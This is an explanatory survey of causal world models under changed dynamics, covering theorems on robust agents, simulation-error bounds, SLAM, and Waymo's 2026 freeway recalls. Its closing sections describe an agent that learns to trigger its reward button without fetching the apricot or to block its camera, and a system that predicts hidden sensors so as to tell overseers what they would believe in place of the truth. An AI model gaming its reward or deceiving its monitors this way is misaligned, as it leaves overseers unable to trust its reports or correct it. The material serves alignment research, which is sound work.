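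In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026) tested the value of random actions in simulated tasks where several agents must coordinate. They replaced a share σ of the experts' choices with random ones and trained 1,240 models. Models that had learned a more accurate causal graph also predicted better under new policies, but this link disappeared among models with the same σ, because the random actions had improved both the graphs and the predictions. A causal graph helped only when agents saw only part of the scene or met a new layout, and using a corrupted graph was worse than using no graph.

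In the warehouse, replacing half of the operator's speeds with random ones would bring the recorded slip rates to 29.5% for slow drives and 31% for fast ones. These rates are still misleading, but if the engineer has recorded which drives had random speeds, she can get the correct rates from those drives alone.

### Testing learned causal models

*WhatIf* (2026) explains that ordinary training doesn't require a world model to separate physical mechanisms from patterns specific to the policy or scene. Several recent projects add causal structure to the model, but the conclusions their tests support depend on what changed between training and testing.

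Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, added a module that arranges the latent state as a graph of causes and effects. One test used a simulation of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The researchers changed a position or velocity, ran the simulation again and asked the model to pick the correct outcome from a set of candidates. Across eight models, the module raised the score by an average of 102.5%, and in one case the score rose from 11.0 to 41.0.

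Gravity worked the same way throughout, so this is evidence about new states under unchanged dynamics. The proof that the module finds the correct graph also requires access to the true state during training, which a simulator can provide but a warehouse usually can't.

*Do-JEPA* (2026) describes a test that can reverse a visual shortcut without changing the physics. A simulated three-fingered robot pushes a block, and the model must judge whether a different first command would have moved the block differently. In training, part of the image's appearance correlates with the answer at about 0.9.

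| Test | Visual shortcut | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Reversed | As in training |
| Mechanism | Unrelated to the answer | Heavier block |
| Combined | Reversed | Heavier block |

Of the three tests, only the visual one changes a single factor. The mechanism test makes the block heavier and also breaks the shortcut, so a model that relied on the shortcut would lose accuracy even if it handled heavier blocks perfectly. *Do-JEPA* acknowledges that this shift is not purely physical. A fourth test, with a heavier block and the shortcut intact, would separate the effect of the added weight from that of the broken shortcut.

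In *Scaling to Adapt* (2026), a world model learned several rules of movement in a grid, one at a time, and was then tested on pairs of them. Without further training, its predictions were right 31.6% of the time with no examples from the new environment and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples. But when the new environment contained a gate that blocked horizontal movement, a kind of rule missing from training, the model often predicted movement through it. The examples made it less accurate in the cases where the gate mattered.

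### From the observed sites to the next one

Suppose an engineer has avoided all these problems and found that traction predicts slipping equally well at every site so far. To conclude that it will do so at the next site, the engineer must also assume that any relation unchanged across the observed sites is unchanged across a wider class of environments that includes the new site.

Kamath and colleagues examined when this premise is true. It can't be true for an arbitrary class of environments, because someone could always add one that breaks the relation. They also proved that gradual change between environments isn't enough. Suppose predictions based on traction are correct 80% of the time at every temperature above freezing, and that this accuracy falls by one percentage point for each degree below freezing. The accuracy changes without jumps, but data from sites above freezing would not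 reveal the decline, no matter how many sites were sampled.

They do prove that the full method works under a stricter kind of regularity. If the inputs and outcomes have finitely many values, and the probabilities are analytic functions of whatever varies between environments, then almost any two environments are enough. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere, so a relation can't stay constant above freezing and then start to decline below it. Slip data alone can't establish whether a real warehouse meets this condition, which depends on the warehouse's physics.

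Testing a rule at randomly selected sites can also show how often it might fail. If the engineer had chosen the traction rule in advance and it had then succeeded at two such sites, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate across all sites would still be about 78%, because a rule that fails that often would pass both tests about 5% of the time (0.22 × 0.22). Thirty successes in thirty tests would lower the limit to about 10%. Successes at the sites that led the engineer to choose the rule don't count, and the limit applies only to the population sampled, so a sample of heated warehouses gives no limit for cold stores.

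The relation may also hold at the new site but be less useful there. Suppose low traction readings are right 95% of the time and high readings 65%. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is 80%, but at a site where 90% of readings are high, it falls to 68%. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors, where the one with the lower error in training has the higher error elsewhere.

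Knowing why a relation holds is better support for the extra premise than the number of sites. Traction affects slipping through friction, so an engineer can list conditions that might make the reading unreliable, such as ice, loose grit or a worn test wheel, and collect data under each. The engineer can't make such a list for floor colour without first finding out why dark floors were slippery at site A.

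## What can be proved about models under changed dynamics

Even after tests at many sites, a model of the dynamics will contain some error. If an engineer can bound that error, they can also prove a bound on how much it reduces the robot's performance.

### How a small error grows

Suppose a robot follows a fixed policy and earns a reward between 0 and R at each step. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the robot can expect from that state, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of roughly 10 steps, and 0.99 to roughly 100. The largest possible value is R + γR + γ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − γ).

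An engineer predicts this value with a model P̂ of the true dynamics P. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the error in that prediction. Assume that the engineer knows the rewards and that, for every state and action, the predicted and true distributions of the next state are within ε of each other in total variation. In other words, the model never misjudges the probability of any event one step ahead by more than ε. The true and predicted values are

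V(s) = r + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

V̂(s) = r + γ Σ P̂(s' | s, a) V̂(s')

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s') + γ Σ P̂ (V(s') − V̂(s'))

The first sum is the cost of expecting the wrong next state. The model misplaces at most ε of the probability, and the best and worst states differ in value by at most R/(1 − γ). The second sum contains the errors from all later steps, and it can't exceed the largest error at any state, Δ. Therefore

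Δ ≤ γ × ε × R/(1 − γ) + γ × Δ

Δ ≤ γ × ε × R/(1 − γ)²

The horizon enters twice because a longer run has more steps at which the prediction can go wrong, and each wrong step affects more later steps. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits a simulator's error at each step into wrong responses in the right state and drift into the wrong state. Here the rewards are known, so all of the error comes from drift.

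With ε = 0.01, the bound is 9% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.9 and 99% at γ = 0.99. The second figure is almost useless, since two values can never differ by more than 100%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overstates the drift. It lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, so that after 100 steps all of it is in the wrong place. In fact, at least 0.99^100, or 37%, is still in the right place. Their corrected bound, as a share of the largest value, is

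γε / (1 − γ + γε)

This gives a bound of 8.3% at γ = 0.9 and 49.7% at γ = 0.99. The bound can't be improved, because some cases reach it. Suppose a robot earns one point per step while a box stays on a table. Its model predicts that the box will never fall, but each push has a 1% chance of knocking it off, after which the robot earns nothing. At γ = 0.99, the predicted value is 100 points and the true value is about 50.

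By the same formula, an environmental invariant has to be strict. To keep the error in a policy's predicted value below 10% of the maximum, the model's error at design time plus the invariant's tolerance must be at most 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0011 at γ = 0.99.

When a model is used to choose a policy, the loss can be twice the error in the model's value estimate for a single policy, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. At γ = 0.99 with a 1% model error, Lobel and Parr's bound on this loss is therefore 99.5% of the maximum value.

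### Accurate in every state

The lemma requires the error to stay below ε for every state and action, including those missing from the data, so a low average error isn't enough. Suppose a warehouse robot's model is perfect on 999 of 1,000 stretches of floor, but on the last one it predicts that a locked door is open. The average error is only 0.1%, but if the door would make a good shortcut, the planner will send the robot there on every trip. Planning tends to find such errors because it looks for the routes that the model rates most highly.

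Checking the condition would also take a lot of data. Estimating one probability near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 trials. A task with only 1,000 combinations of state and action would need 9.6 million trials, and the dynamics would have to stay the same throughout.

For a single fixed policy, the engineer needs to check only the states that the policy reaches. That is much easier, but the check no longer applies if someone retrains the policy or a collision knocks the robot off its usual path.

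Total variation also exaggerates small errors in physical movement. If a push moves a box exactly 10.0 cm and the model predicts exactly 10.1 cm, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their distance is 1, the largest possible, even though the prediction is good enough for most tasks. Other bounds, such as Zhang, Lyle and colleagues' result on shared latent dynamics, avoid this by assuming that nearby states behave alike.

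### Planning for the worst case

A designer who can't make the error small can instead plan for a set of possible dynamics. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner looks for the policy whose worst result over the whole set is as good as possible:

maximise over policies: the minimum, over all P in the set, of the policy's value under P

If this worst-case value is W, the robot's expected score is at least W under any rule in the set, because W is the minimum over those rules. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each rule is, and the robot doesn't have to work out which one applies. But W is an average over runs, so a single run can still score lower. The bound also may not hold if the true rule is outside the set, or if someone moves the camera and the robot misreads its state.

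As with domain randomisation, covering a wider set worsens performance under normal conditions, and it usually lowers W too. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a delivery along a short aisle, or nothing if it slips. A longer route is always dry and earns 6 points.

| Chance of slipping that the planner allows for | Route chosen | Guaranteed score | Score if the true chance is 5% | Score if it is 60% |
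|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% only | Short | 9.5 | 9.5 | 4 |
| 0% to 20% | Short | 8 | 9.5 | 4 |
| 0% to 50% | Long | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Using the widest set lowers the score by 3.5 points on every ordinary delivery. That may be sensible if a slip could injure someone, but then the designer should include the injury in the score.

The planner of Ceriscioli and Mohan averages over possible shifts. If it assigned a probability of 90% to the 5% slip rate and 10% to the 60% rate, the short aisle would have an expected score of 8.95, so the planner would take that route instead. It does better on average if those probabilities are right, but it gives no guarantee for a day when the floor is wet.

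Standard robust algorithms add a further cost, because they choose the worst rule separately for each state and action. This lets them work backwards one step at a time:

V(s) = max over a of min over P of [r + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')]

The designer may have meant that a hidden weight is on either the left or the right of the box for the whole run, but the algorithm also allows for a weight that changes sides between pushes. If the box turns left on the first push, a robot could normally aim the next push to compensate. The algorithm assigns no benefit to this because the weight could have moved. Requiring the weight to stay on one side would give a better plan, but that plan is generally much harder to compute.

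### What good behaviour implies about a model

The simulation lemma and robust planning start with a model and bound how badly a robot can do with it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) started instead with agents that do well under many changes in their environment, and proved that such agents must have learned a model.

The causal model is a network of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It gives the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, or score, that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is the best possible policy's expected utility minus its own.

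The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing it at a constant, shifting it by two units or swapping yes and no. A mixture picks one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. The theorem requires two assumptions about the task:

1. The decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment. An agent that predicts whether a robot's wheels will slip meets this condition, but one that drives the robot doesn't.
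2. No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. Otherwise the agent could do well without knowing anything about them.

If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all such tasks its policies determine an approximate causal model of the environment. When δ is zero, they determine the exact network and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. When δ is positive, the model may miss weak causal links, and the error in its probabilities grows linearly with δ while δ is small compared with the best achievable utility.

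"Almost all" excludes finely balanced tasks, which have zero probability under any smooth distribution over tasks. In one such task, a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average. The best decision never depends on that variable, so the agent's choices contain no information about it.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Anyone with an approximate causal model that includes all the common causes can work out policies whose regret grows linearly with the model's error.

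### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether a robot's wheels will slip. It can't observe the floor but is told which intervention is in force. We want to find the chance of slipping on a wet floor, whose true value is 40%.

If someone wets the floor, the best prediction is "no slip". If someone forces the wheels to slip, the best prediction is "slip". Now mix the two, wetting the floor with probability q and forcing a slip otherwise. The expected scores are

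"no slip": 0.6 × q

"slip": 0.4 × q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.6 × q

The two predictions have equal expected scores at q = 5/6, so an optimal agent switches its prediction there. Because we know the scoring rule, we can work backwards from the observed switch to find that the chance of not slipping on a wet floor is 1/(2q) = 0.6. On a dry floor, where the chance of slipping is 10%, the agent switches at q = 5/9. The two switch points differ, so wetness affects the chance of slipping.

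The same procedure then applies one step further back, for example to whether a leaking roof makes the floor wet. At each step, interventions hold the other variables fixed, leaving one unknown probability to solve for.

An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.05 points, its switch point lies between 0.79 and 0.875, and our estimate of the 60% chance falls between 57% and 63%. Doubling the permitted regret roughly doubles that range, as the theorem predicts.

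### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that decisions don't act through the environment, which excludes nearly everything a robot does, including pushing a box. It also doesn't cover changes that add new variables, such as a magnet under a table where magnetism never mattered before. It excludes new scoring rules and selection bias, as when staff start giving the robot only the boxes they found hard to move.

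Losing an input counts as one of the changes the agent must handle. If a camera fails, the agent has to do nearly as well as the best agent without that camera. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* disputes calling this a local intervention, because fixing a variable at a constant also changes everything that depends on it, whereas hiding it changes only what the agent can see. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the proof, because Richens and Everitt explicitly include lost inputs.

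The post also calls it unnatural to tell the agent which intervention has taken place, since real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection. They argue that coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This defends the conclusion that robust agents need a causal model, but it doesn't explain how an agent could detect the change.

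The class of changes is also very large, since it includes every mixture of local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes would need some causal knowledge, but not the full causal model.

### When actions change the world

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions affect the utility through the environment, as when a robot moves objects or uses tools. The paper also applies the result to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

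An earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the conditions for the method. The agent's policy must be exactly optimal under every mixture of local interventions. For a single decision, whoever extracts the model must already know which variables the action affects directly, and with what probabilities. For a sequence of decisions, they need to know this only for effects within the same time step, and the method can recover how an action changes the next state.

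The sequential version also assumes that the transition probabilities don't vary with time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system. During the rainy season the soil is already saturated, so irrigation would appear to have no effect on moisture in data from two consecutive days, which would be wrong in the dry season. They suggest adding time to the state, but then the agent has to be optimal under interventions on time as well.

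### Many goals in one fixed world

The theorem of Richens and colleagues that general agents contain world models concerns a different ability, achieving many goals while the dynamics stay fixed. Its general bound on the model's error, for an event with true probability p, is

√(2 × p × (1 − p) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and δ is now a failure rate. If δ = 0.5, the agent achieves each goal at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

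This proof also relies on the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has to push a box ten times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, that the box goes straight at most k times or that it goes straight more than k times. If each push goes straight with probability 0.7, a good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 6 and "at most k" when k is 7. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the probability is close to 0.7. More pushes narrow the estimate, which is why longer goals require a more accurate model. An agent whose goals all concern the very next step can be optimal without revealing anything about these probabilities.

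*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe. Its proof needs fewer goals than the original proof, but it still assumes that transition probabilities are fixed.

That assumption limits what either theorem can show about a change in dynamics. An agent may have an excellent model of a dry floor because it achieved many goals there. After a spill, its policy still contains the same model, which is now wrong.

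Richens and colleagues also point out that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose puddles and glare always appear together in a warehouse. A robot can plan for any goal there using a model that predicts both, even if the model doesn't include which one causes the other. If new lights then remove the glare, the robot needs to know that puddles cause glare, and not the reverse, to predict that the floor will still be wet.

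### When nobody says what changed

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. Suppose a box may have a weight hidden on the left or on the right, it looks the same either way, and each case calls for a different push. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must have different memories in each when it chooses the push. If its memories were the same, it would choose in the same way and do badly in at least one case.

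The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that in each condition a near-optimal agent reaches the shared state at step t with probability at least ρ, that no action is good in both conditions, and that a wrong action costs at least g. If the agent's expected score is within e of the best possible, define for each condition

η = e / (ρ × γ^t × g)

The distributions of the robot's memory in the two conditions must then differ in total variation by at least 1 minus the sum of the two η values. For example, if the robot always reaches the box at step 10, γ is 0.99, a wrong push loses 10 points, and the robot is within 1 point of the best score, each η is 0.11. The two distributions must then differ by at least 0.78, where 1 means no overlap.

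Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach the end of the upper or lower arm, but in half the cases the up and down controls are swapped. An agent that chose an arm blindly would succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
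| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than blind choice because the two conditions gave it contradictory training signals, and it often stalled at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent network did no better when given information about the controls, so its failures probably come from training difficulties rather than missing information. Each figure is an average over only eight training runs.

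When the agents first reached the fork, nothing in their memories showed whether the controls were swapped, because they had only moved along the corridor and only a vertical move could reveal a swap. After they had entered an arm and returned, a simple classifier could tell in at least 97% of cases whether the controls were swapped, using the memories of the agents that had a memory.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that such evidence will be available in time. If the robot gets only one push and can't test the box first, no policy can be near-optimal for both positions of the weight.

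### Does capability justify trust?

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large class of changes to its environment must have a causal model. Their theorem assumes that the agent copes with change, so combining it with the other theorems doesn't show that a capable agent will cope because it must have an accurate model of the world. The theorem also doesn't show that a given robot has low regret under those changes, and the robot's success in one building isn't evidence that it does. A finite set of tests can't cover every mixture of interventions either.

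Richens and colleagues' converse result, that a good causal model is enough to work out good policies, doesn't fix the argument, because someone still has to work out those policies knowing which change has occurred. They also note that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Suliga and colleagues' robot did plan with its model, and it still failed every run after someone hid a weight in the box.

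Trust can also mean confidence that an agent will do what people want. A presentation by the research group Causal Incentives (2024) lists the ability to understand harm and manipulation among the consequences of robustness, but understanding harm doesn't make an agent avoid it. By Richens and Everitt's converse, an agent can use an accurate causal model to pursue any utility function that depends on the modelled variables, including a harmful one.

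The theorems help engineers inspect an agent, because the proofs include procedures for extracting its model. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Engineers could check an extracted model against physical tests, such as how far a box slides. Doing this for a robot that works from camera images would be much harder, and the proofs don't show that it is practical.

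The theorems can also rule out designs. If the training data and any justified assumptions leave the causal model undetermined, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the changes that Richens and Everitt consider. The warehouse data would have this problem if an engineer couldn't tell from them whether low traction causes slips or slipping causes low readings. An engineer can also reject a policy without testing it if the policy uses only the current image and boxes that look the same need opposite pushes.

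## Invariants that depend on maps, people and the system's own actions

The proofs in the previous section concern causal rules that hold until someone intervenes. Deployed robots also rely on less durable facts, such as a pillar standing where the map shows it, a lane being open, or pedestrians waiting at the kerb. People can change any of these within minutes, and sometimes the robot changes them itself.

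### Treating landmarks as fixed

A robot in an unfamiliar building must use the same sensor readings to work out both its own position and the positions of everything around it. Roboticists call this simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). They usually make the problem solvable by assuming a static world, where landmarks stay put while the robot moves.

This helps because it reduces the number of unknowns. Suppose a robot stops at 10 places along a corridor and measures its distance to the same 5 landmarks at each, which gives 50 readings. If we measure positions from the first stop, the unknowns are the positions of the other 9 stops and the 5 landmarks, 14 in all. The spare readings let the robot average out errors. If every landmark could move between stops, the robot would have to find 50 landmark positions as well as the 9 stops, or 59 unknowns from only 50 readings.

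Wheel sensors that measured the nine moves would bring the total to 59 readings, which is just enough. But the robot would have no spare readings to check the wheel measurements against, so any wheel slip would cause an undetected error in the map.

A single moved object can also corrupt the robot's estimate of its position. Suppose the robot's map shows a door, a trolley and a pillar ahead, and someone pushes the trolley 0.9 m farther away. The robot estimates its position from each landmark by subtracting the measured distance from the landmark's mapped position.

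| Landmark | Mapped position | Measured distance | Implied position of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 4.0 m | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| Trolley | 5.0 m | 5.9 m | −0.9 m |
| Pillar | 6.0 m | 6.0 m | 0 m |

The robot is at 0 m, but if it averages the three estimates, it places itself 0.3 m too far back. If it then redraws the map from that position, it also shifts the door and the pillar by 0.3 m, and that error remains after someone puts the trolley back.

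The simplest defence is to reject readings that disagree with the rest. Here the median of the three estimates is 0 m, which is correct. This works only while most of the landmarks are static. If the trolley and the pillar were instead two markings on a bus that pulled forward, two of the three estimates would be −0.9 m, and the median would wrongly indicate that the robot had rolled backwards. Passengers in a stationary train make the same mistake when the train beside them leaves.

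Another defence is to recognise the kinds of things that move. DynaSLAM, which Bescos, Fácil and colleagues published in 2018, uses a neural network to remove people and vehicles from each camera image before the robot locates itself. It also compares views to find other moving objects, such as a chair that someone is pushing. Removing every vehicle discards parked cars, which are good landmarks until they move.

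VDO-SLAM, by Zhang, Henein and colleagues (2020), can track moving objects instead of discarding them because it assumes that each object is rigid. In the corridor, five extra landmarks on a moving trolley would add 50 readings but only 14 unknowns, 5 for their positions on the trolley and 9 for the trolley's movements. Assuming that objects don't change shape is weaker than assuming that they don't move, but it suits a trolley better than a person.

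A shelf that staff moved overnight is harder to deal with because it is standing still when the robot returns, and shelves seldom move. The robot needs other landmarks to tell whether the shelf has moved or the robot itself is in a different aisle that looks similar.

### Waymo's maps

Driverless cars often carry detailed maps made in advance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes the company's maps as a "prior" and as another input alongside the sensors. The maps help in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and they free the onboard computer to process what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo says it updates the maps continuously.

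A prior, in statistics, is a belief held before the evidence comes in. Suppose the map shows a lane as open and such lanes turn out to be closed one time in 1,000. A camera program reports a closure for 95% of closed lanes and, by mistake, for 1% of open ones. After one report, the probability that the lane is closed is

0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%

A second, independent report would raise the probability of a closure to about 90%. If the car had already assigned a 50% probability to a closure that night, a single report would have raised it to 99%.

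So a good map can make a car slower to recognize a rare change, and advance notice can make it faster. These figures are invented, and Waymo doesn't publish how its cars weigh the map against the sensors. An earlier section showed that changes to lanes and crosswalks are rare, so a designer might reasonably give the map a lot of weight. But that section's figures don't cover lanes that a road crew closes for one night.

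### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into lanes that road crews had closed. The best record of the earlier events is the company's account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver.

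| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars passed ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, then recalled and updated the software by June 29 |
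| October 1 to November 9 | Eleven more closed-lane incidents | California barred the cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports the November figures from the recall documents. That recall appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with the newer sensors described earlier. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a repair.

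According to the June filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. A car that doesn't recognise the cones has misread the state of the road, whereas one that recognises them and drives through anyway has chosen a bad action. The repair addressed both faults by improving recognition, ranking construction zones above other hazards and making the car slow down when it might be inside one.

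Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its filing, and it did not blame an out-of-date map anywhere else in the document. Missing information may have contributed, since crews had planned the Phoenix closures in advance and the company's response included "operational changes that better identify" such closures. But a stale map alone would not explain why the cars also drove past signs that their sensors might have been expected to pick up.

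It is also unclear whether the June repair failed or the autumn incidents involved a different fault. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company attributed the autumn incidents only to unusual circumstances. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stressed the pattern, and its spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions for the events of May 18. In one of the latest incidents, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, while Rivers lists three incidents on November 9.

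None of these sources gives the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate. Potter notes that Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a car can be safer than a person on average and still be unreliable when a particular convention changes.

As with a repainted road, only a convention had changed, but other people were relying on the new convention. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a car is dangerous on a road that workers or police believe is effectively closed. A worker who steps into a coned-off lane has stopped watching for traffic there, so a model trained on ordinary traffic would be wrong about both the lane and the worker.

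### Orders from a police officer

Waymo's second November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It came after a collision. Claims Journal reports that a car followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a software update on November 6, before filing the recall.

Rivers summarises the problem as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Plausibly, the car treated the loss of the signal as the end of the order, though Waymo has not confirmed this. If an officer holds up a hand and a lorry then blocks the car's view, the order is still in force, so the car has to remember it and have some rule for when it ends.

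A similar problem arose on Interstate 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles carrying out a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan's first one was confusing, but Hogan slowed down anyway. No sign shows the temporary speed limit, which exists only because other drivers understand what the police want.

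This kind of failure is hard to fix permanently. NHTSA is also investigating whether a Waymo update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Thousands of dark signals at once

In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and this rule worked well. But as a precaution, a car at a dark signal would occasionally ask for confirmation that its choice was safe, and so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested.

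Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. A simple queue shows how the same procedure can work at one scale and fail at another. Suppose ten people answer the requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day the fleet sends 5 a minute, and nobody waits long. During a large outage it sends 30 a minute, each as easy to answer as before. The queue then grows by 10 requests a minute, so after 20 minutes 200 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 10 minutes.

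The procedure depended on the invariant that cars would seldom need help at the same time. That is reasonable when one signal fails because of a broken part, but a power cut can disable thousands of signals at once. Repeatedly testing cars at one dark signal at a time would not have exposed the problem.

Waymo doesn't report how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so it is unclear how much they added to the congestion. The company attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself. It has since begun sending the cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but the cars now depend on that information being right. They also need to notice where police have taken over an intersection, as happened that weekend, because an officer's directions replace the four-way stop.

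A waiting car also delays the traffic behind it, which may include other cars from the same fleet. To that extent, the fleet helped create the conditions it drove in.

### A relation that held because the agent was restricted

An agent can also break an invariant just by becoming more capable. The Arbital page *Environmental goals* gives a toy problem that isolates this effect. People want an agent to put an apricot on a plate. Whenever there seems to be an apricot on the plate, an observer presses a button that rewards the agent.

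The problem describes the environment with variables E₁ to Eₙ. E₁ is 1 if there is a real apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. During training, the designers restrict the agent's actions, for example by cutting off every number in its output at 0.5. Under this restriction, only the first m variables ever change, and the others stay at zero. While they are zero,

R = E₁

so the reward R always matches the goal. Once the agent can act freely, it can change the other variables too, and for some of their values it receives a reward without an apricot. The problem also stipulates that this reward is easier to get.

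Suppose fetching an apricot needs an output of 0.4 and works 60% of the time, while pressing the observer's button directly needs an output of 0.9 and works 99% of the time.

| What the agent learned to seek | Restricted: reward | Restricted: apricots | Unrestricted: reward | Unrestricted: apricots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apricot | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The reward | 60% | 60% | 99% | 0% |

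The two agents behave identically in training, so no amount of training data of this kind could distinguish them. Training also doesn't favor the first agent, because it selects for reward and both receive the same amount.

The rule P(s' | s, a) is the same in every column of the table. The button worked whenever something pressed it. A designer who had assumed stable dynamics would have been right, and the agent would still have stopped fetching apricots. The relation "reward means apricot" resembles the accidental regularities of earlier sections, such as training boxes that all weigh 2 kg, but it held because of a limit on the agent, and giving the agent more freedom removes that limit.

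A better camera might not help. Arbital adds that a realistic version of the problem should let the agent interfere with its later observations, for instance by putting a screen in front of the camera. Otherwise an agent that had only learned to produce a particular image would seem to have solved it.

Arbital outlines two untested approaches. The first is to identify E₁ as a hidden cause of the readings while the agent is passive, then train an agent that keeps pursuing that cause as its powers grow. The second is to widen the agent's range of action in stages, each of which adds a new way to cheat. In the early stages, the agent receives an extra signal when it has earned a reward by cheating. The designers then switch that signal off and check whether the agent has learned to avoid cheating in general. An agent that stopped learning would pass this test trivially, so the agent must also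 get better at providing apricots.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comments on the page that the second approach is easier to try but may teach the agent too narrow a lesson. An agent that had learned only not to tamper with the button might be no use if somebody else did.

### Sensors that the system can deceive

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI alignment, studies a related problem called eliciting latent knowledge. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The system may have information the camera doesn't show, such as that someone has replaced the diamond with a fake. The aim is to train the system to report that information.

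The system could report what is true or what a person would conclude from the camera. Both ways of answering fit the training data equally well, because they agree in every case that people can label correctly. They differ in the cases that matter most, when the sensors are misleading.

One proposed remedy is for engineers to install extra cameras or microphones whose readings the system never has to predict. People check these before they label an answer, so they will sometimes notice tampering that the first camera missed. An answer based only on the first camera would then be marked wrong during training.

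The center's counterexample is a system that predicts the extra sensors anyway. It might detect them, or infer where people put them from what people did in the past. It could then report what a person would conclude from all the sensors, which might take little more computation than before. Its answers would fit the new training data perfectly but be wrong whenever every sensor was misleading.

A reader replied in a comment under the post that a system trained only on data from before the new sensors existed would be unlikely to allow for them. That seems right as long as the system can't discover them later. The center says the failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

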